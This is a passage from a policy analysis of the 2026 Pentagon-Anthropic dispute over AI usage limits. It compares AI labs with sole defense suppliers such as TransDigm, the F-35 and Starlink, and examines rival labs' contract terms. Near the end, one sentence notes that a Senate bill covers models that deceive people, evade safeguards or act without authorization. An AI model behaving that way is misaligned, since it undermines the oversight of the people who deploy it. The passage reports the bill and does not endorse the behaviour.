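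Hegseth also had more to lose by backing down. He had set a public deadline, and a source familiar with his thinking said in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that his "bottom line is 'all lawful uses.'" Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reports that an official acknowledged in February that the fight was a useful way to set the tone for talks with OpenAI, Google and xAI. A concession to Anthropic would have weakened the Pentagon's position with all three. The NSA had made no public demand and could use Mythos quietly while the designation stayed in place.

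The government was also inconsistent about the ban elsewhere. In mid-July the Air Force told contractors to remove Anthropic's products from weapons and control software by 1 September, then within a month told them to stand by because of the litigation. Some of the NSA's freedom may reflect the same inconsistency. The cases were also not independent, since the NSA's talks came after Anthropic had shown that it was willing to lose a contract over its two bans.

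One pair of cases can't separate these causes. It does show that a US security agency will keep using a lab's model while another part of its department punishes that lab for its terms, so the Pentagon's reaction was not the only one possible. It is weaker evidence that the NSA reacted differently because it had no substitute. A better test would be what the NSA demands once its classified networks can run several models as good as Mythos. If it then insists on "any lawful use", the lack of a substitute was probably protecting Anthropic's terms. If it keeps the carve-out, the officials or the nature of the work probably mattered more.

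## What sole suppliers to the military have gained from being needed

The NSA had used Mythos for only a few months when officials described its work, so the case can't show what a lab gains over time from a military customer with no substitute. Makers of spare parts, fighter jets and satellite links have had such customers for years. Most have used that position to charge more or to keep repair work for themselves. SpaceX is one of the few to have limited what the military may do with its product, as it did with its Starlink satellite network in Ukraine. Such limits would be the closest parallel to an AI lab's safety terms.

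### TransDigm's spare parts

TransDigm makes aircraft parts, many of which the Pentagon buys from it without competition. In 2019 the Pentagon's Office of Inspector General found that $16.1 million of the $26.2 million the military had paid the company for 46 parts, or about 61%, was excess profit.

Contracting officers had asked TransDigm what 15 of the parts cost to make. It refused to tell them, so they could either buy the parts anyway or go without. At least five officers said they needed a part so urgently that they had to pay TransDigm's price. For eight parts, officers justified the price as the "best obtainable", which was accurate because no other company sold them.

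A second audit, in 2021, found that TransDigm had made at least $20.8 million in excess profit on 105 parts. That was more than half of the $38.3 million it had collected on 153 sole-source contracts between 2017 and mid-2019, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Seeks Refunds as Pressure Piles on Spare Parts Maker TransDigm*. The auditors counted any profit above 15% as excess. Bloomberg's *TransDigm Faulted at Pentagon for $21 Million in Excess Profits* reports excess profits ranging from 2.8% to 3,850.6%.

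Purchasing rules helped TransDigm. The DoD Office of Inspector General explained that the law doesn't require contracting officers to compare a price with the seller's costs for small sole-source contracts. The auditors later got cost data from TransDigm for all but one of the contracts, but Selinger notes in *Auditor says TransDigm overcharged US DoD for aircraft parts* that the contracting officers didn't have this data when they agreed to the prices.

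TransDigm returned some of the money in 2019, refunding about $16 million. An executive called the refund "in the best interest of the company" and not an admission of wrongdoing, Defense News (2021) reported. Members of both parties had criticized the company, and at a hearing Representative Ro Khanna spoke of "war profiteers" who "hold us hostage". Most of the contracts in the second audit probably predate the refund, so that audit can't show whether the criticism changed TransDigm's prices.

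TransDigm's refusal to share its costs was also a term, and the company enforced it against the military for as long as officers needed the parts. But the sums were tiny for the Pentagon, and the refusal didn't stop anyone from flying a mission. A customer may accept a supplier's terms for years when they cost little and don't disrupt its work.

### Repairing the F-35

When a military buys an aircraft, it doesn't automatically get the drawings and manuals needed for repairs. The manufacturer usually owns them, so the military needs "data rights", which are permissions to use the documents and pass them to other repairers. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, compares a military without data rights to someone attempting a major car repair with no manual.

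GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2025) partly blames the Pentagon, whose staff don't always plan which rights they will need and struggle to check the documents they receive. GAO notes that the law already gives the department unlimited rights to certain data for operating and maintaining its systems. But those rights are of little use if staff don't notice when the documents are incomplete.

The best-known example is the F-35 fighter, which Lockheed Martin builds. The Maritime Executive reports that the Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps all depend on the manufacturers' contractors for approved repairs, and that the manufacturers set the costs and schedules. As of March 2025, the Pentagon did not own an illustrated breakdown of the aircraft's parts.

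Because of this dependence, Lockheed has kept work that the military might otherwise do more cheaply. Marine Corps Times (2023) reported GAO's warning that the obstacles to taking over more of the work would cost the government billions of dollars a year unless it found a cheaper approach. Lockheed's control of data can't account for the whole sum, because the obstacles also included a lack of spare parts, poor training for mechanics and slow expansion of the military's repair depots.

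In 2023 GAO recommended that the Pentagon decide which repair work the government should do and what data it would need, and the Pentagon agreed. A later GAO report on the F-35 still listed access to technical data as a risk. A buyer can get such data most cheaply before it chooses an aircraft.

GAO's criticism is about cost and delay, not about Lockheed forbidding missions. According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, a prime contractor with no viable competitor can end up "dictating terms, timelines, and costs", but the terms discussed there are commercial.

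### What defense mergers did to prices

Auditors tend to look where they suspect a problem, so TransDigm and the F-35 may not be typical. *The impact of industry consolidation on government procurement* (Carril and Duggan, 2020) covers the defense market as a whole. A wave of mergers in the 1990s left the Pentagon with fewer suppliers. The five largest contractors' share of contract dollars rose from 21.7% in 1990 to 31.3% in 2000, according to NBER's *DoD Contractor Mergers Upped Use of No-Bid, Cost-Plus Deals* (2018).

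The mergers reduced competition in some product markets more than in others. If two merging companies both made missiles but only one made ships, the Pentagon had one fewer missile supplier but the same number of shipbuilders. Carril and Duggan used detailed contract records to compare how purchasing changed in the markets most and least affected by the mergers. This helps separate the effect of the mergers from changes that affected every market, such as cuts to the whole defense budget.

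Carril and Duggan found that the Pentagon then awarded a larger share of its spending without competition or after receiving only one bid. It also moved from fixed-price contracts towards cost-plus contracts, under which the government pays the contractor's costs plus a markup, so the government rather than the company bears the risk of overruns.

But they found no evidence that the mergers significantly raised the cost of large weapon systems or total spending in the affected markets. They infer that the government's power as a buyer kept the companies from charging more, since it is often the only purchaser.

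Buyer power is a plausible explanation, but Carril and Duggan only inferred it from the lack of a price rise. The mergers may also have cut the companies' costs enough for profit margins to rise without a price increase. A finding of no significant increase also does not rule out a modest one, especially among large weapon systems, which are few and differ greatly.

These results are compatible with TransDigm's profits. Congress and senior officials watch the price of a new bomber, and its maker wants to win the next big contract. No senior official watches the price of one small part, and the officer who needs it this week has almost no bargaining power. The Pentagon's size protects it mainly when it has time to negotiate as one large customer.

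### Starlink near Crimea

Starlink provides internet access through thousands of satellites in low orbit. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, a cyberattack knocked out the satellite service Ukraine's military was using, and Starlink terminals arrived within days. The New York Times, in a 2023 article carried by Deccan Herald, reported that more than 42,000 terminals were in use in Ukraine. Soldiers said the time between finding a target and hitting it had fallen from nearly 20 minutes to about one. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's digital minister, called Starlink "the blood of our entire communication infrastructure". Ukraine talked to other satellite companies, but officials conceded that none could match Starlink's reach.

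SpaceX could enforce its terms in ways Anthropic could not with Claude Gov. It knows each terminal's location, speed and altitude, and it can block service by area (geofencing).

In September 2022, Ukraine asked for Starlink coverage near Crimea, which Russia had seized in 2014, to steer explosive sea drones into Russian warships. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, refused because he feared that Russia would respond with nuclear weapons. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk described his refusal as shutting off existing coverage. Musk replied that there had never been any coverage in Crimea, and Isaacson later conceded that his account was flawed, according to a Reuters investigation carried by Insurance Journal (2025).

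Musk does appear to have shut off coverage elsewhere. Kyiv Independent's *Musk ordered Starlink shutdown during Ukraine's 2022 Kherson counteroffensive, Reuters reports* recounts that three people told Reuters he ordered an engineer to cut service near Beryslav, in the Kherson region, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive that autumn. Geofencing is also imprecise. Ukrainian troops lost their connection when they advanced into territory that SpaceX had blocked, and officials had to message the company to have it restored. Fedorov said SpaceX answered "very promptly".

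No military contract obliged SpaceX to help Ukraine when Musk refused the Crimea request, because the company was donating terminals at the time. PBS's *Elon Musk's refusal to provide Starlink support for Ukraine attack in Crimea* (2023) reported that Frank Kendall, Air Force secretary under President Biden, said the military needed assurances that commercial systems would be available in war. Otherwise, he said, they were only "a convenience and maybe an economy in peacetime". The Pentagon's worry about vendors' limits therefore predates its dispute with Anthropic, and officials of both parties have shared it.

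### Who set the terms after the Pentagon paid

In June 2023 the Pentagon confirmed that it had a contract for Starlink in Ukraine but gave no details, Defense News (2023) reported. Two people familiar with the deal told The New York Times that it covered 400 to 500 new terminals, and that the Pentagon would decide where in Ukraine those terminals worked. Militarnyi's *SpaceX relinquishes control of ‘Ukrainian’ Starlink terminals to Pentagon* quotes Isaacson as saying that Musk gave up this control to distance himself from responsibility for the war. If so, the Pentagon did not have to force him to give it up.

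A later contract raised the number of terminals in Ukraine with access to Starshield, a more secure military version of Starlink, from 500 to 3,000, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Gets US Contract to Expand Ukraine's Access to Starshield* (2024). That was still a small fraction of Ukraine's terminals.

In August 2026, SpaceX kept its main limit on Starlink, which let Ukraine use the service on its own territory, including the parts Russia occupied, but not inside Russia. Mascaro, Madhani and Binkley (2026) reported in *Moscow views SpaceX’s Starlink as a grave threat* that President Zelenskyy had asked President Trump to help get Musk's permission to use it there. The Financial Times then wrote that Musk was open to the idea but that the White House would have to approve it. But three sources told Taradiuk and Zadorozhnyy (2026), in *Musk opposes allowing Ukraine to use Starlink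 for strikes on Russia*, that Musk was still opposed. Musk and Trump may each have been able to block the change.

In October 2026 even Starshield, the military version of Starlink, proved less firmly under government control than it had seemed. On 14 October a Ukrainian communications specialist reported that Starshield terminals on drones had stopped working above 100 mph. He said the military had received no warning and the change had disrupted several missions, according to The Insider's *SpaceX limits StarShield speeds on Starlink terminals used by Ukrainian drones* (2026). Ukraine said drones were stopping in flight and falling out of the sky, according to CBS News' *Elon Musk's Starlink and Starshield, and what they mean to Ukraine* (2026).

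Musk first said that the US government owned and controlled Starshield (Mukhina, *Starshield systems are owned and controlled by the US government*, 2026). Six days later, sources told CBS News that Musk himself had decided to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX's satellite network (*Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say*, 2026). On 24 October, Musk acknowledged that SpaceX had throttled the service. By then, according to CBS News, Ukraine had its old speeds back after more than a week of disruption (*Ukraine says Starlink speeds restored as Elon Musk admits SpaceX throttled service*, 2026).

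The 2023 deal reportedly let the Pentagon decide where certain terminals worked. It may not have covered how fast they could move, and some of the terminals that failed in October may have been outside the deal. Either way, SpaceX could still change the service because it ran the network.

### The price of using Starlink in weapons

SpaceX treated the Pentagon's own use of Starlink differently. In March 2026, after a photograph appeared to show an American attack drone in the Iran war carrying a Starlink terminal, Musk wrote that the commercial service's terms forbade its use in weapons. He said the ban applied "to all users" and that such use "is shut down when discovered". He added that Starshield was a separate network for the government.

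SpaceX then asked for more money, according to *Pentagon spars with SpaceX over Starlink price hike during Iran war* (Jeans, 2026). The Pentagon had been paying about $5,000 per terminal. SpaceX argued that the drones belonged in its aviation tier, at $25,000 a month. Pentagon officials objected that this fee was meant for aircraft, not for drones that connect for a few minutes or hours before they explode. But they were stepping up the bombing and agreed to pay, which almost doubled the cost of each drone from about $30,000.

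Musk called the report "false" and the Pentagon's spokesman called it "wrong", but neither identified an error. Jeans had seen Pentagon documents and spoken to sources, so the account of a price dispute is probably right. Officials tried to renegotiate the price during a ceasefire in April, when they were under less pressure.

SpaceX's ban on weapons had little effect on the Pentagon, which could buy a version of the service without that restriction. Ukraine could not pay to remove the ban on use inside Russia. SpaceX enforced its terms against a foreign army that depended on it and charged its own government more, as a company would if it wanted revenue from Washington and feared being blamed for attacks on Russia.

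### The quarrel between Musk and Trump

When Musk criticized Trump's spending bill in June 2025, Trump replied that the easiest way to save money was to "terminate Elon's Governmental Subsidies and Contracts" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). SpaceX had roughly $22 billion in federal contracts. Musk initially threatened to retire Dragon, the spacecraft that carries NASA's astronauts to the International Space Station (Fox Business, *White House reviewing SpaceX contracts as Trump-Musk spat loses steam*).

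On 9 June the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, asked the Pentagon, NASA and other agencies for a "scorecard" on each SpaceX contract. Each scorecard listed the contract's value and whether a viable competitor existed, according to *Trump officials reviewed SpaceX contracts, found most too critical to cut* (2025), a summary of a Wall Street Journal report. Officials concluded that the Pentagon and NASA could not do without most of the contracts. Semafor's *SpaceX keeps NASA key contracts following Trump spat* (2025) also reported this conclusion.

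Eight months later, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon had replaced Claude by October. Trump had considered cutting off both companies, and SpaceX, which had no close rivals, kept its contracts. But he and Musk had softened towards each other within about a week, so the White House may also have lost interest in punishing SpaceX. Their quarrel was also not about limits on use, so although it shows that a supplier with no close rival can survive a president's anger, it doesn't show that SpaceX could have imposed a restriction on the Pentagon.

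### Why arms makers rarely restrict use

Once a company sells a missile, it has no further part in its use and can't see where it goes or call it back. Even Lockheed, which the military needs for repairs, could hinder a mission only by delaying parts or maintenance. Doing so would breach its contracts and ground aircraft that the military needs for other missions.

Arms makers also have almost nowhere else to sell. The Heritage Foundation's *Promoting Defense Industry Competition for National Security’s—Not Competition’s—Sake* describes a market with a single customer, the Pentagon, and high barriers to entry. Foreign sales usually go through the US government too, as Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon official, told The New York Times. A contractor that refused to supply one war could lose every later order, and in some cases the government could legally compel it to supply.

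The government usually writes the specification as well. A company knows what a bomber does before it bids to build one, and it can decline to bid if it objects. It therefore has little reason to accept the work and then try to limit how the bomber is used. Andrew Hunter, then the Air Force's head of acquisition, told reporters after the Crimea episode that he expected anything the service bought to support combat when necessary, and arms makers have built their business around that expectation.

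SpaceX, by contrast, operates its network continuously, designed it for civilians, and gets only about 20% of its revenue from the US government. Clayton Swope of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that SpaceX's large commercial market gives it more leverage than a traditional contractor has.

### How AI labs compare

Claude, as the Pentagon used it until 2026, resembled both the F-35 and Starlink in some respects.

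| | F-35 | Starlink | Claude at the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the military gets** | Aircraft it owns | A service SpaceX runs | A model that Anthropic can't alter or shut off after delivery |
| **What it still needs from the supplier** | Parts, repairs and technical data | Constant service | New versions and expertise |
| **Close rivals** | None for repairs that need the manufacturers' data | None of comparable reach | Several |
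| **Supplier's other customers** | Mostly allied governments | Mostly civilian | Mostly civilian |
| **Limits on use** | None reported | No use inside Russia, as of August 2026 | Two bans, until the Pentagon changed models |

Like Lockheed, a lab knows things about its product that the Pentagon doesn't. The Pentagon could run Claude Gov without Anthropic's help but couldn't train its successor, just as it can fly an F-35 but can't make every repair. Before signing a contract, it could ask for something like data rights, such as test results and records of how the lab adapted a model to classified work. These would help a rival take over, but they wouldn't let the Pentagon improve the model on its own, because that also takes the lab's staff, training methods and computing power.

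A lab that withholds updates puts less immediate pressure on its customer than Lockheed could by withholding parts, because an old copy of Claude keeps working, while an F-35 without replacement parts stops flying.

A lab that runs its model in its own cloud, as OpenAI planned to do for the Pentagon, is closer to SpaceX because it can interrupt the service during an operation. The October throttling gave the Pentagon a recent example of what such a supplier can do without warning, though OpenAI's contract may forbid it.

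Large civilian sales make it easier for a lab to refuse a military customer. Anthropic got a far smaller share of its revenue from the Pentagon than SpaceX gets from the government. Carril and Duggan credit the military's power as a buyer with holding down weapon prices. That power should be weaker over AI labs, which can sell elsewhere.

Anthropic, unlike SpaceX, had competitors, and the Pentagon was testing rivals to Claude within weeks. Ukraine has put up with Musk's limits for four years because no other network could do the job, and the European Union's planned alternative was not due to start launching until 2027 at the earliest.

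## How rival suppliers weaken one lab's terms

SpaceX could keep its limits on Starlink in Ukraine because no other company had a comparable network. Anthropic had several capable rivals, and one of them accepted an "all lawful use" term days before the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. Anthropic's power to keep its two bans therefore depended partly on what other labs were willing to sign.

### One permissive rival is enough

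So far, the customer's best alternative in the bargaining model has had no restriction. If every lab imposes one, the customer compares what each lab's AI model is worth with that lab's restriction in place.

In the earlier example, the customer's current model is worth 100 a year, the best rival is worth 90, and the customer spreads a switching cost of 30 over three years. The customer will accept a restriction that costs it up to 20 a year. If the rival adopts a restriction that costs the customer 15 a year, that limit rises to 35, so the first lab can now keep a restriction that costs 25.

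A third lab can undo this even with a worse model, so two careful labs can protect each other's terms only while every permissive lab is well behind them. If the third lab's model is worth 80 and has no restriction, the customer prefers it to the rival's, which is worth 90 minus 15, and the limit falls from 35 to 30. Once the third lab's model is worth more than 85, the limit drops below the first lab's restriction of 25 and the customer leaves.

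Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff in March that he expected at least one rival, probably xAI, to tell the government, in effect, "We'll do whatever you want", according to Tillipman's *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026).

### Why a seller might want a competitor

Large buyers often create second sources deliberately. Government agencies and other important customers used to insist that a chipmaker let another company manufacture its designs. Intel had such partnerships with AMD and others until 1986, when it made itself the only supplier of its 386 processor.

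A seller can gain from a second source too. Farrell and Gallini (1988), in *Second-Sourcing as a Commitment*, studied a monopolist whose customers must pay to set up a new product before using it. Customers who expect the seller to raise its price afterwards may never set it up. If the setup cost is large, the seller can earn more by committing to future competition.

An example with invented numbers shows why. A product is worth 50 a year to a buyer for two years and costs the seller 10 a year to supply, but the buyer must first spend 60 on setup. Once the buyer has spent the 60, a sole seller can charge the full 50 in the second year. The buyer would then lose 10 overall even if the first year were free, so a buyer who foresees this doesn't buy. Now suppose a competitor will enter in the second year and push the price down to 10. The buyer expects to gain 40 that year, so it will pay up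 to 30 in the first. The seller can then make a profit of 20 instead of nothing.

If setup costs only 20, the seller doesn't need the competitor. It can charge 30 in the first year and 50 in the second, for a profit of 60. With a competitor it could charge 70 and then 10, for the same profit. Farrell and Gallini likewise found that when setup costs are small, the seller can usually do as well without the commitment.

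Buyers can fear new restrictions as much as price increases. A second lab on the classified networks in 2025 might have made the Pentagon less alarmed about depending on Anthropic, though it would also have made Anthropic easier to drop. But a second lab that accepts "all lawful uses" offers the customer what the first lab refuses to sell. A lab that cares more about its limits than its later profits should therefore worry about such a competitor, but welcome one that has the same limits.

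### The deals of 2026

By 23 February, xAI had signed an agreement to put its Grok model on classified systems under the "all lawful use" standard, as Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reported. The Pentagon was also speeding up talks with Google and OpenAI, and officials insisted both would have to accept the same standard. One source said OpenAI was "not close to getting a deal".

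OpenAI announced its deal four days later, within hours of the break with Anthropic. Altman later admitted the company had "rushed" and the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position, and a user boycott helped push Claude to the top of the App Store. Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, attributes OpenAI's 2 March amendments to this backlash.

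The amendments added the wording on personal data bought from commercial sellers. OpenAI said the Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

Google confirmed its own classified deal in late April, a day after more than 580 employees urged its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse. The Next Web reported that the contract permits use for "any lawful government purpose".

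The Pentagon's seven agreements of 1 May were with SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and the startup Reflection. Oracle joined the same day. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies were still finalizing the details (*Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI*, 2026).

### What the rivals' contracts forbid

Anthropic's two limits would have applied even to lawful uses. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave the example of combining records of Americans' movements and web browsing, which the government can legally buy without a warrant. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defense, but said today's models were not reliable enough to power them.

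The table compares these limits with the terms that OpenAI has published and those that journalists have reported for Google and xAI.

| | Anthropic's position | OpenAI, as amended | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Surveillance of Americans** | No mass domestic surveillance | No "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including with bought data | "Should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight | No public limit |
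| **Autonomous weapons** | No weapons that select and engage targets with no human involved | None "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control" | "Should not be used for" them without appropriate human oversight | No public limit |
| **Safety filters** | Claude Gov has trained refusals and a monitor, which the California court found could not block requests | OpenAI keeps "full discretion" | Google must help adjust them when the government asks | Not public |
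| **What the wording adds to existing law** | Two new bans | A limit on using bought data; nothing clear on weapons | Little that Google could enforce | Nothing public |

OpenAI's weapons clause mostly restates existing rules, mainly Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon wrote and can change. OpenAI says its contract refers to the rules as they stand today, so later changes would not loosen it. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (2026) argues that courts would instead read "lawful purposes" to mean purposes that are lawful at the time of use.

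The published text only partly supports OpenAI. It cites the directive by date in a sentence about testing weapons before deployment, but the sentence about human control refers to "Department policy" without a date.

The surveillance amendment does more. According to the blogger thezvi in *A Tale of Three Contracts* (2026), Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, wrote that a ban on using commercial datasets for intelligence would go beyond current law. Carson also described how a hostile Pentagon lawyer might get around it. Surveillance law defines "surveillance" narrowly, so the lawyer could say that analyzing bought data doesn't count. The lawyer could also argue that "tracking" and "monitoring" imply continuous activity, so a single search for everyone who visited a certain mosque and booked a flight might be allowed.

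Tillipman sees two more weaknesses in the ban. It covers only "intentional" surveillance, so the Pentagon could argue that information about Americans was a by-product of some other task. It also begins "Consistent with applicable laws", which may let the Pentagon decide how far the ban reaches. Even so, the ban is the clearest new limit in any rival's public terms.

Google's wording is weaker. eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*, citing The Information, reports that the contract gives the company no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making". "Should not" also reads more like advice than a ban. The phrase about human oversight may qualify the surveillance wording as well as the weapons wording, in which case the contract would allow mass surveillance with a human supervisor. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind,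 criticized the deal as "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

No contract can stop a forbidden use as it happens. The government acts on its own reading of the terms, and under ordinary procurement rules a contractor usually has to keep working while it pursues a claim for money. Tillipman notes that the AI deals may be a more flexible kind of agreement, under which a lab has only the remedies it negotiated. Anthropic's bans have this weakness too, but an explicit ban at least gives military lawyers and whistleblowers a rule to cite.

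### The Pentagon's move to several models

Emil Michael told reporters in September that the Pentagon had made a mistake by being "solely reliant on one model", Vincent reported. In May, the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* set out the new policy of building "an architecture that prevents AI vendor lock".

This policy makes sense even for a customer with no objection to safety terms. Lauren Kahn, the former Pentagon official, told DefenseScoop in *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) that people who can compare several models learn faster where each goes wrong. That would help with her earlier worry that users would trust a new model too much. A single rule for every supplier also means an officer doesn't have to remember which lab forbids what.

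The Pentagon may also have wanted the deals as leverage over Anthropic. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) cited a New York Times report that officials hoped the deals would push the company to drop its objections to "any lawful use".

Not all of the eight suppliers with agreements offer a substitute for Claude. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle are on the list largely because they provide cloud infrastructure, and Reflection had not publicly released a model when Warren wrote in July. But the Pentagon also wants open models, which it can run from its own copy of the files. Smaller suppliers also benefited. Stone (2026), in *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals*, reported that the military was asking a 19-person startup for demonstrations and ways to move faster.

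Having several suppliers could make a customer more tolerant of one lab's limits. If the Pentagon could use Grok for work that Anthropic forbids on Claude, it would lose little by accepting those bans and would have less reason to fear Anthropic's control. Anthropic could then keep both its terms and its customer, but the forbidden work would go ahead on another model. The Pentagon has not taken this approach with Claude.

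### A design that makes any model replaceable

Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, propose a more thorough approach than buying several models: the military should own all the software that determines how a model is used, so that it can replace the model without rebuilding everything else. They call this control "decision sovereignty" and argue that a military can lose it even if a human approves every action, because the vendor may have shaped the options that the human sees.

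Their design has six layers:

1. **Input:** software records where data came from and how reliable it is.
2. **Models:** one or more replaceable models analyze the data and return answers in a common format.
3. **Routing:** state-owned software decides which model gets each task and what to do if it fails.
4. **Rules and review:** the military applies its own limits and sends some answers to human reviewers.
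5. **Authorization:** a designated person or body must approve any consequential action.
6. **Records:** logs keep the model's version, the prompts and any human intervention, so that staff can investigate mistakes or return to an earlier version.

This would remove most of the leverage a vendor gets from being embedded. If a model refused a lawful task, the routing software could send the task to another model. If a vendor changed its rules in an update, the military could stay on the old version. If a vendor withdrew, the military would switch models or continue with reduced abilities. Wei and Shu want buyers to ask before they sign whether the mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy or withdrew.

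In the bargaining model, the design lowers the switching cost S. That helps a customer only if a good rival exists, so it would have done little for the NSA when no other model could match Mythos on its networks. It also wouldn't help a customer escape a limit that every lab imposed.

The paper is a conceptual argument with no experiments, and Wei and Shu keep the inner workings of their system secret. Judging by Maven, the idea seems partly right. Palantir had already made its models easy to swap, but the Pentagon still needed months for testing and approvals. To switch quickly, a military would have to keep several models tested and approved all the time, which costs money even in years when it never switches.

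The authorization layer resembles Anthropic's weapons limit, since no model's output could trigger an attack by itself. But the military would own that rule and could remove it.

### Whether Anthropic's refusal lowered or raised its rivals' terms

The 2026 deals look in some ways like a race to the weakest terms. xAI accepted the Pentagon's standard while Anthropic was still resisting it. Google's contract, signed two months after OpenAI's, was reportedly more permissive, and Google agreed to adjust its safety settings on request, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Each new supplier reduced the Pentagon's need to offer concessions to the next.

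But Anthropic's refusal may also have led its rivals to ask for more. OpenAI's first published contract language did not mention purchased data, and the company added a mention only after people compared the deal with Anthropic's position. According to thezvi, who relied partly on private sources, the Pentagon had insisted in its last talks with Anthropic on being able to analyze large amounts of third-party and public data on Americans. If that is right, OpenAI got in writing, three days after the break, some of what the Pentagon had refused Anthropic.

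Google showed signs of this too. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 100 Google workers asked for limits like Anthropic's on military use of Gemini the day before Hegseth's deadline. Google later proposed its own wording on surveillance and autonomous weapons during its negotiations, according to The Information. The Pentagon's standard did not require such wording.

OpenAI might have held some of its red lines even if Anthropic had not refused. Anthropic's refusal probably made it embarrassing for a lab to sign a contract that did not mention surveillance or weapons at all, but it did much less to preserve binding limits. At the start of the year, the only model on the Pentagon's classified networks came with two outright bans. The public terms of its replacements contain one clear new limit, and Carson already saw ways around it.

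The unpublished terms could change this assessment. In July, Warren asked Hegseth whether the contracts were identical and whether any company had received narrower language that the Pentagon never offered Anthropic. If one had, that would strengthen the case that Anthropic's refusal helped the labs that came later.

### Common terms and joint refusals

Labs would have less reason to undercut each other if they all sold on the same terms. OpenAI says it asked the Pentagon to offer every lab the terms in OpenAI's contract. It also says the Pentagon plans to convene a working group of labs, cloud providers and officials, which could discuss a common template.

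A template can also lock in the weakest terms. Hegseth's January order already does this for the Pentagon. Tillipman reports that the General Services Administration has drafted a similar clause to stop models used by civilian agencies from refusing work because of a vendor's own policies. The Pentagon has little reason to adopt a stricter template while at least one good supplier will accept a looser one.

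Antitrust law may keep the labs from agreeing among themselves to refuse certain uses. According to thezvi, OpenAI believed the law prevented it from even consulting Anthropic about terms. US law forbids many agreements between competitors about how they will sell, and a joint refusal to supply a customer can be an illegal boycott. Good intentions may not be a defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that the ban protected public safety.

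A court might be more lenient toward an agreement among labs against mass surveillance than toward one that affects prices. But the labs would be taking that legal risk with a government that is both their customer and an enforcer of antitrust law. Each lab can lawfully decide on its own to refuse, even if it expects others to do the same, and labs can lobby Congress together. Neither option would prevent a lab that wanted the business from accepting it.

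### Limits in statute

A law would bind every supplier. If Congress banned a use, every "all lawful uses" clause, including xAI's, would exclude it, and the Pentagon could not avoid the ban by changing models. Both sides' arguments point towards this solution. Amodei complained that the law had not caught up with AI, and Michael objected to companies replacing rules that had gone through the democratic process.

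Anthropic's two bans would require different laws. A surveillance law would have to cover the analysis of data that the government can already legally buy, and define when surveillance counts as "mass". Amodei objects to autonomous weapons largely because they are unreliable today, so a strict testing requirement might address his objection better than a permanent ban.

Congress has moved slowly, mostly through the annual defense bill. The act for fiscal year 2026 gave Congress more oversight of autonomous weapons, including access to the Pentagon's legal analysis, according to Lawfare. In April 2026, Axios reported that Congress was still far from passing limits on military AI. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted a "five-second rule" to give people at least a few seconds to consider an AI weapon's proposed action, which would be a very low bar for meaningful human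 control.

The bill for fiscal year 2027 has gone further on weapons. In July, the Arms Control Association reported that a Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons (*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). The draft provisions also cover AI procurement, according to the legal research group LawAI. By mid-October, the full House had passed its version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026).

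That month, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged Congress to put robust limits in the bill, which suggests that the think tank did not expect the drafts to be enough. A separate Senate bill, S. 4656, also covers the Pentagon's use of AI. One of its provisions covers models that deceive people, evade safeguards or act without authorization. That provision addresses how a model behaves, whereas Anthropic and the Pentagon were arguing about what people may use a model to do.

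## What a government can do that other customers cannot

The executive branch used its existing powers against one lab while Congress was still debating limits for all of them. A company that dislikes a lab's safety terms can stop buying, complain in public or sue over the contract. The US government can also tell its other agencies to stop buying, press private companies to do the same, compel a company to supply it, or restrict a product's export. In the bargaining model, each of these additional powers raises P, the penalty for refusing beyond the lost sales.

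### One rule for every contract

The mildest of these powers is imposing standard terms on suppliers, which any large buyer, such as a supermarket chain, can also do. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Hegseth's January order put "any lawful use" into every Pentagon contract for AI services. The Pentagon had already demanded the same freedom for its contractors and subcontractors.

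Unlike a supermarket, the government writes some of the law that its contract terms refer to. What counts as "lawful" depends partly on rules the Pentagon writes, such as Directive 3000.09, and on how the government's lawyers interpret the rest of the law. A lab that signs the clause accepts the government's view of the law until Congress or a court overrules it.

The order also gave labs less reason to hope that one office would settle for less. It still left negotiators some discretion, since Emil Michael kept exchanging draft contract language with Amodei until 4 March.

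### The two threats of 24 February

Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, met Hegseth and other officials on 24 February. According to Heck, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors "would never hold any veto power over" the department. He did not say that Claude was insecure or open to tampering.

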